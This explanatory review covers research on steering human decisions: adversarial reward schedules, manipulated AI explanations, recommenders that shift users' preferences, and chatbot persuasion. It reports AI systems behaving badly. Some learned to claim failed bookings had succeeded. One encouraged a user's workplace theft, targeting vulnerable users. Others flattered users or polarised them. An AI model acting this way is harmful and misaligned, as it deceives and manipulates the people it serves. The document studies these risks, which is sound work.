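A company with a good model of its customers could test thousands of prices, defaults and page layouts on the model, then use whichever sells the most of its chosen product. The company would not need to know why it works, as long as the model correctly predicts how customers' choices change with conditions, including conditions no customer has met before. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave an early demonstration that this kind of search can work on people. The recurrent networks it used to predict people's choices were small, with between three and ten units each.

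### Training one program against another

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers train a recurrent network on records of people playing a game under ordinary conditions, until it predicts each player's next choice reasonably well. This network, which they call the learner model, uses the softmax rule.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the learner model and train another program to steer it. On each turn, the steering program receives the learner model's internal state, which summarises the choices and rewards so far, and decides which rewards to offer next. It scores a point whenever the learner model picks the researchers' target option. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learns by trial and error which offers earn the most points over a whole game. Training it directly on people would take far too many volunteers and too much time.

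When a real person plays, she makes the choices instead of the learner model. The model uses them to update its internal state, then passes that state to the steering program, which sets the next reward.

A steering program that succeeds against the learner model may not succeed against people. The program may push the game into situations absent from the original records, where the learner model's predictions are poor. It could then exploit the model's mistakes instead of people's habits. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem, and they tested the result on new volunteers in three experiments.

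### Rewards that nobody sees

In one experiment, a player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face shows whether she has won a cent, but she never learns what the other square would have paid. Before each choice, a program trying to steer her toward a target square decides whether each square will pay on that turn. It has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it can't simply put more rewards on the target.

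Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 484 earlier players and tested the steering program on 157 new ones. On average, the new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The program did better against the learner model, at 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest the two groups of players may have differed.

The program's main tactic was to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to find them. If the learner model estimates a 92% chance that she will choose the target, she has only an 8% chance of finding a reward placed on the other square, but that reward still counts toward the square's quota of 25. If those probabilities held all game, she would find about 2 of the other square's 25 rewards (25 × 0.08) and about 23 of the target's.

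However, a low probability of choosing the other square is not enough to make it look worse. Over 100 turns, the same player would choose it about 8 times, and 2 rewards in 8 tries is the same rate as 23 in 92 on the target. The program also has to time its rewards, placing them on the other square when she is least likely to choose it and withholding them when she is likely to try it. In one simulated game, the learner model tended to return to the target straight after an unrewarded try of the other square, and the program repeatedly put a reward on the other square at that point.

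The program also rationed the rewards for choosing the target. It gave several in a row at the start and then only occasional ones, which were enough to keep the learner model choosing the target. When the learner model began to choose the target less, the program briefly gave rewards more often to bring it back.

### Mistakes and trust

In another experiment, a program steered people towards mistakes. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and not press it when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. The second shape appeared on 10% of 350 trials. The program controlled only the order of the shapes and, unlike in the game with the squares, received no information about the individual player. The 139 people who got its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who got a random order.

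People in the random condition had made more of these errors late in the task, and the program moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It couldn't put them all there, because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The effect is modest, and some of it could come from differences between the two groups, because the researchers had to collect the random-order data first to train the model. Still, the result shows that a program can affect behaviour without rewarding anyone or adapting to the individual.

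In the last experiment, the steering program played the trustee in a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units of play money and can send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of the program using a learner model based on 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random. They trained one version to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

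The profit-seeking version started with generous repayments, which encouraged people to invest, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage larger investments. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fairness-seeking version.

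The fairness-seeking version, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two. It also had to plan ahead, because equal shares are impossible when the investor sends too little. If she sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. But if she sends 4, she keeps 16 and the trustee receives only 12, so she is ahead even if she gets nothing back. So the program repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments, as the profit-seeking version had, and later returned amounts that evened out the earnings. The same method can make people better or worse off, depending on the goal its designer sets.

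### A contest between models and intuition

The game with two squares came from the Choice Engineering Competition. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to find out whether quantitative models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. A designer who relies on rules of thumb might use the primacy effect, the strong influence of first impressions, and put all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's at the end. A choice engineer would instead use a model to search for the best of about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements.

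Entrants could submit a fixed schedule, which sets every reward in advance and is the same for all players, or an adaptive one, which sets each reward based on the player's choices so far. The two types competed separately. In all, 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played against the entries.

In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful method in their task. The winning model was CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), developed by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. It combines several tendencies, such as repeating one's last choice and occasionally trying something else. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the schedule based on CATIE did significantly better than those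 based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

But an algorithm built on a psychological idea got the highest score in the competition. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the algorithm, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Two of them had been testing fixed schedules on colleagues, who, according to *Behind RaCaS*, kept saying they thought they had figured out the logic. This suggested that people might enjoy finding a pattern and stay with an option to follow it.

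RaCaS therefore rewards choices of the target in a regular pattern. At first, every second choice of the target wins. The interval grows in stages until every fifth choice wins, then shortens again towards the end. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when she has settled on the target again. RaCaS places many of the other option's rewards on turns when the target is due to win. A player who has worked out that her fourth choice of the target will win has little reason to try the other option on that turn. Any rewards left for the other option come at the end.

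Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS, played by 262 people in total, led players to choose the target 69.8% of the time. On average, players won about as many rewards as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won more rewards (28, compared with 24.6 for the rest), partly because they were more likely to find the ones left for the end.

It is less certain that regularity caused the effect. RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards at well-chosen moments, a tactic that Dezfouli and colleagues' program found without a built-in assumption that people like patterns. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of a pattern from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. An experiment could test this by varying the regularity of the target's rewards while hiding the other option's rewards equally well.

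### Did the quantitative models win?

Both versions of RaCaS outperformed every other entry, fixed or adaptive, so the conclusion that quantitative models won can hold only for fixed schedules. Even there, the CATIE schedule's win over intuition was narrow. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules based on psychological principles, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that the better one reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the CATIE result. The CATIE schedule may have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group without clearly beating the best of them.

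RaCaS also does not prove that psychological ideas work better than models, because it could respond to each player and the CATIE schedule could not. Dan and Loewenstein had estimated this advantage by simulating a Q-learning player. The best fixed schedule they found led the simulated player to choose the target 64% of the time, and an adaptive schedule raised this to 70%. In the competition, the two versions of RaCaS had a similar lead over the best fixed schedule, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points.

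A fairer comparison is between RaCaS and the program by Dezfouli and colleagues, which was both quantitative and adaptive and reached 70% in the same game. The groups of players were different and the program was not a competition entry. Still, RaCaS, which two researchers based on a good hunch, did about as well as the program's network, which was trained on hundreds of people. A company or government might therefore be able to steer people without an accurate model of them, as long as it can watch what they do and respond.

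### Changing the reasons an AI system gives

In these games, the program controlled the rewards. An AI adviser can also influence a decision through the reasons it gives, even if its recommendation stays the same. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this with four tasks. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. For each case, an AI system gave a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation gave each feature, such as a person's education or working hours, a score for how strongly it counted for or against the recommendation.

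Li and Yin recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to different explanations. They used these data to train a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. To create a new explanation, they then started with random scores and adjusted them step by step to raise the network's predicted probability of the decision they wanted. The scores still had to add up to support the AI system's actual recommendation. The procedure requires no access to the AI system, so someone who controlled only the display could use it.

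In the harmful version, Li and Yin chose the scores to make people's decisions less fair. In the income task, for instance, they pushed participants to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. They measured fairness by comparing false positive rates and false negative rates between groups. In this task, a false positive is a person wrongly judged to earn more than $50,000, and a false negative is a person wrongly judged not to.

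The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair than two standard kinds of explanation did, but only on some measures. The gap in false positives grew in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives grew in the task on biased texts. The toxicity task showed only a marginal effect. Three of the eight comparisons were clearly significant, which is a weaker result than Li and Yin suggest when they say such explanations can "easily" influence people.

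Li and Yin also used the method to help people decide when to trust the AI system. They combined people's independent judgements with the system's recommendations, which gave better answers than either alone. They then chose explanations that pushed participants towards the combined answer. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where participants who saw standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

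Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, whether the purpose was harmful or helpful. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so the ratings show only that the altered explanations didn't arouse general suspicion. Someone who was warned, or who could see both versions, might still spot the difference.

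### Steering people who work with AI

Later work applies the idea to people who use an AI system repeatedly and adjust how much they rely on it. *Learning to Lie* (2025) studies an AI member of a team that tries to lower the team's score. The researchers model how much each member influences the others' answers and how this changes over time. One version of the model is simple enough for them to set the AI's influence to zero and estimate how the team would have scored without it. The AI is rewarded for the difference, and it plans its answers over the coming rounds because a wrong answer may do damage now but reduce its influence later.

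Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, examined the same trade-off in simulations. An attacker who makes an AI system err too often teaches its users to ignore it, so a few attacks when users rely heavily on the system can do more harm than frequent ones. The profit-seeking trustee similarly built up trust before exploiting it. However, real people may lose or regain trust at a different rate than Fan and colleagues' simulated users. There is also little research on the human side of such attacks. Of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI systems, Fan and colleagues found only 9 that dealt with it meaningfully.

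### How far do these results apply outside the laboratory?

The participants had little at stake. In the game with two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues paid them 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward, and players in the competition were paid at the same rates. The players who resisted RaCaS by dividing their choices evenly earned less than four cents more than the others. A person choosing a mortgage has more reason to compare options, ask someone for advice or take a day to think.

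They also had no reason to prefer one square to the other before the game began. Moving somebody from 50% to 70% when she doesn't care which option she picks is weak evidence of how far the same method would move a vegetarian towards choosing a steak. Li and Yin's tasks involved more meaningful judgements, but these were about strangers and had no consequences for the person judging.

The programs' control over information was just as important. Hiding a reward works only if the player can't see what the other option would have given. A shopper can often look up a competitor's price or hear from a friend who bought the other product, and no single company controls everything she learns. The method seems better suited to an app or an online game, where one company decides which rewards and offers a user sees and may show other users different ones.

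In some ways, steering was harder in the laboratory than it often is in life. The rules required equal rewards for both options, whereas a shop can discount the product it wants to sell. Each game also lasted only one session, while a shop can keep trying for months. So the 70% figure is not an upper limit on what steering can achieve. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest treating RaCaS's result as a lower bound, because they chose many details of the algorithm arbitrarily and could improve them. That is reasonable for this game but not for ordinary life, where they say the algorithm may be less effective.

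Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies of nudges outside such games. It found an average effect (Cohen's d) of 0.04 (uncertainty interval 0 to 0.14) after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16. The two numbers measure different behaviours, and some nudges may work well despite the low average, but with such a large difference, it would be risky to predict effects in daily life from the game.

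A steering program also needs the right model of the person. In the simulations below, researchers tested programs on the kind of player they were built for and on a different kind. The figures show how often the simulated player chose the target.

| Simulated player | Type of schedule | Program built for this player | Program built for a different player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Dan and Loewenstein) | Fixed | 64% | 53% |
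| Q-learning (Dan and Loewenstein) | Adaptive | 70% | 52% |
| Network trained on Q-learning (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Adaptive | 73.8% | 55.2% |
| Network trained on people (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Adaptive | 76.4% | 58.1% |

Steering loses most of its effect when it is based on the wrong model. A program built to steer Q-learning got the network trained on data from people to choose the target 58.1% of the time. Its lead over 50% was less than a third of that achieved by the program built for the right model. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, schedules built for the wrong model did worse than putting the target's rewards first, which got the target chosen 55% of the time. Q-learning is a reasonably good model of how people learn, so a model can be useful for describing behaviour without being a good basis for steering it.

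This protection is weaker against someone who can keep collecting data. Dezfouli and colleagues propose testing a schedule on people, retraining the model on their responses, and repeating this until the schedule has the desired effect. They expect this to work in many cases but did not test it. A researcher would have to recruit new volunteers for each round, but a large website gets new responses from its users every day, so it could correct a wrong model much more easily.

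The same process could serve purposes that people would welcome. Dan and Loewenstein give the example of a teacher who invites a different guest lecturer each week and knows which ones are more interesting. A model of how students respond could help her spread out the best lecturers to keep attendance high all year. Health programmes could use phone sensors to reward gradual progress towards a goal such as more exercise. In *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025) took an early step by testing a computer model of such gradual rewards in an experiment where 54 people used a mouse to search for a hidden circle. That task is very different from exercising more, so a health programme would need to test its model on the people it is meant to help.

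## Do AI systems learn to change people's preferences without being told to?

The programs in the two-square game steered players towards a target because researchers had given them one. A recommender system, which picks the videos, articles or products a user sees next, usually has no such target. Its designers reward it for clicks, ratings or time spent on the site. But what a user sees affects her tastes, and her tastes affect how much she clicks, so the system may get more reward by changing her tastes than by serving the ones she already has.

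### When a change of taste pays

Suppose a user clicks on a video about topic A with probability 0.5 and on one about topic B with probability 0.3. Ten videos about B would get her interested in the subject and raise her probability of clicking on later ones to 0.8. Over 10 steps, showing A gets 5 clicks on average and showing B gets 3. Over 30 steps, A gets 15 and B gets 19: 3 from the first ten videos and 16 from the other twenty. B is 2 clicks behind after ten steps but then gets 0.3 more clicks per step than A, so it is ahead from step 17.

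A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click always shows A. In this example, only a system that plans ahead has an incentive to shift her taste. It can learn to do this by trial and error, without any concept of taste, if some users saw a run of B videos early in training and clicked more afterwards. The calculation is the same whether B is birdwatching or conspiracy theories.

### Rewards that a system can influence

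Engineers usually represent what a person wants with a single, fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped this assumption. In their model, the reward at each step t depends on the situation s, the system's action a, and the person's state of mind θ, which the action can change:

Total reward = Σ R(s_t, a_t, θ_t)

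A recommender trained to collect clicks over a long period roughly maximises this sum, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. The total is back to zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. They also prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

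Telling the system to satisfy Bob's preferences doesn't solve the problem, because his preferences are different before and after the change. The table shows the best policy under several interpretations of that instruction.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keeps him one and reconverts him if he changes his mind |
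| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The version of Bob that someone considers the right one | Depends on which version they choose |
| Every version of Bob | Does nothing |

One version of the fourth reading relies on the preferences he would endorse after reflection. This is attractive, but somebody has to work out what those preferences are, and a system that serves them may still change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show this. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that judged everything by his original ambition would urge him to write and keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

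The last reading permits an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. This protects Bob, but it would often leave the system with no permitted action. A tutor or a therapy program is valuable largely because it changes people. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious to be practical. They are still fairly hopeful, because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

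Making a system short-sighted is only a partial remedy, because it can encourage clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click now but loses the site some of the user's trust later, so a system that counts only the next click has an incentive to use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for the system to convert Bob.

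### Simulated recommenders

The first tests of these incentives used simulated users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a designer can create the incentive by accident. They started with learning programs that were meant to maximize only immediate results, then added population-based training, a common technique that trains several copies of a program side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best. Although no single copy plans ahead, a copy that has made its users easier to predict scores better at the next comparison and is more likely to be kept.

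In the simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than ordinary ones did. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies through different groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news service. They built the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, so it shows how training can amplify such changes but not whether they happen outside the simulation.

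Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service that recommended political content. A Q-learning program consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to train a recommender not to change users' preferences. They first trained a neural network on 7,500 short histories of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The network estimated each user's current preferences and predicted how they would change under a new recommender. The researchers then rewarded a recommender for content that users would enjoy under three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they had started with,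 and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The third set roughly approximated how preferences would change without a recommender.

The results below come from a version that used the simulated users' true preferences instead of the network's estimates. Each column scores the same recommendations by a different set of preferences, and higher scores are better.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
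|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty satisfied the preferences its users ended up with, but it had no value by the preferences they started with. The penalty largely fixed this, and it also worked when the researchers had to rely on the network's estimates. With the penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

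These figures depend on a world that the researchers designed to give the recommender an incentive to change users' tastes, because some tastes made users more predictable and therefore more profitable. The method also needs a rule linking preferences to choices, such as softmax, and real users may not follow it. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. A user who took up a language because of a well-chosen series of videos would count as having shifted, just as Bob would.

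### Language models trained on approval

Chatbot companies can also train on their users' reactions, such as the thumbs-up button under an answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this could lead to, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and scored its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones.

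Within a few rounds, the model gave harmful answers in all four test settings. In one that resembled therapy, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted approval for a plan to sell medicine from her workplace. The model called the plan clever and advised her on keeping the theft unnoticed. In another setting, the model had to book tickets or tables with a tool that always failed. Users gave low scores when it reported the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

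In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to identify them from the character traits in their profiles and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also learned to target users who liked red when favourite colour was the only difference between the two groups. In a version where half the users were vulnerable and nothing in their opening messages distinguished them, the model had to rely on how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

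Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of it. For example, it told a user who wanted film festival tickets that watching subtitles for several films could be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the reward for misleading users remains after each fix. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem, and they showed no difference in the model that had targeted 2% of users.

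The study doesn't show how many real people would reward such answers, because Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to do so. They argue that a small minority is enough, and the result with 2% supports this. The study also doesn't strictly test preference shift, since the pharmacist wanted to gamble before the conversation began and the model exploited her wish without changing it. A third setting comes closer. Users were unsure about doing something risky, such as trying online bingo, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead. Even so, each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to show whether a chatbot would learn to develop a preference in users that leads them to reward it weeks later.

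There is some evidence from real people that training on approval rewards the wrong things. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that such training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making it better at the tasks. The model had no information about these evaluators as individuals. A chatbot that remembers its users has more information it could use to influence them, as the study with simulated patients suggests.

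### Flattery in deployed chatbots

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users' poor ideas, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but the update did well in automated tests and trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery.

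This is the closest real counterpart to the simulations, although OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. Other companies seem to face the same incentive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained its model on any of these reactions would teach it to flatter.

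Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated conversations higher when they had more potential for such distortion. Rewarding an AI system for user approval would therefore favour these conversations. The study did not follow people over time, so it does not show that their preferences changed.

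Some researchers want models to learn more from individual users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that a model trained on averaged preferences may suit nobody. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. She proposes learning continuously from each user's ratings, corrections and engagement, and considers the risk of manipulation manageable if the same safety limits apply to all users. The case for personalization is strong, but the booking experiment shows that a limit on obvious lies may lead to less obvious ones. A model could also learn how much detail users want from what they tell it, without being rewarded each time they approve.

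### Do recommenders change people in practice?

Experiments with real users have often found small effects. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of their usual ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the study detected no significant change in their political polarisation. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a video site modelled on YouTube, and also found little effect on their opinions.

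These results are evidence against the idea that recommenders quickly transform most people's political views. They are weaker evidence about slow changes, or about tastes in entertainment and shopping, which the two studies did not set out to measure. The average effect can also be small when a few people are strongly affected. If a system shifted 2% of its users by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, which few experiments could detect.

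Turning an algorithm off may also be a poor way to find out what it did while it was on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or chronological feed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some current political questions, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If so, the Facebook study could have missed a change that happened before it began. The X experiment shows that a feed can have lasting effects, but not that the algorithm produced them because they increased engagement.

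A change of taste is even harder to detect from a company's ordinary records. If the user in the first example clicks on more B videos in June than in January, she may have come to like the topic, or the system may have become better at finding the B videos she would always have liked. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing B videos to a random half of users and later offering everyone the same choice of videos, preferably somewhere the recommender doesn't control.

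A difference between the halves would show that the videos had changed what people choose, but not whether people had acquired a new taste or learned about one they already had, as someone does when she first tries olives and likes them. Asking a viewer helps only partly, because in January she may not know enough about B to judge it, and by June the recommendations have already influenced her answer. Click records also can't settle whether a taste acquired this way is really her own, which is a question about autonomy.

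## How far do conversations with AI change beliefs and decisions?

A recommender influences people through what it shows them, while a chatbot can also argue, answer objections and ask people for their reasons. To measure the effect, researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare those who talked to a persuasive chatbot with those who did not. If the chatbot group averages 60 and the other group averages 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all, so the effect is not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

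### What makes a political chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. A total of 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them to take one side of a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across the versions tested was 9.4 points, relative to a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

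A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 3 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which shifted readers' views by 6.1 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But there was a larger gap, 3.5 points, between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size that OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages.

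Hackenburg and colleagues also trained for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This resembles the steering program in the two-square game, with replies in place of rewards. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available Llama models. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

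The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and shared experiences. Across the instructions, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

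Facts also seem to be what persuaded voters in real election campaigns. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. People exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot. In all three countries, the conversations moved potential voters towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The shifts were much larger than usually reported for political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

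### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with people who are good at arguing in text chats about ten British policy issues. They randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, one of several leading language models, or a chatbot that talked about something non-political. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

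The human persuaders were experienced and motivated. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

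| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters access to the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

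The AI lost its advantage when the researchers held it to about the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters typically wrote 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, whereas the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.6 points. The AI also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

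This is good evidence that the AI's lead came from how much it could write. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the limit also shortened the messages and made people wait for them. Even if the claims do persuade people, it is unclear why. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

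Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the advantage extended to giving money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more. The canvassers had to type their appeals, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done on a doorstep. The stakes were also low, since participants could give away only the £1 they had just received.

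The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again asked 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments for their views. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and their earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

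### More claims and more errors

The instructions and training that made chatbots more persuasive in the 2025 experiments often made them less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under most instructions but 62% when it was told to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. Chatbots in those combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

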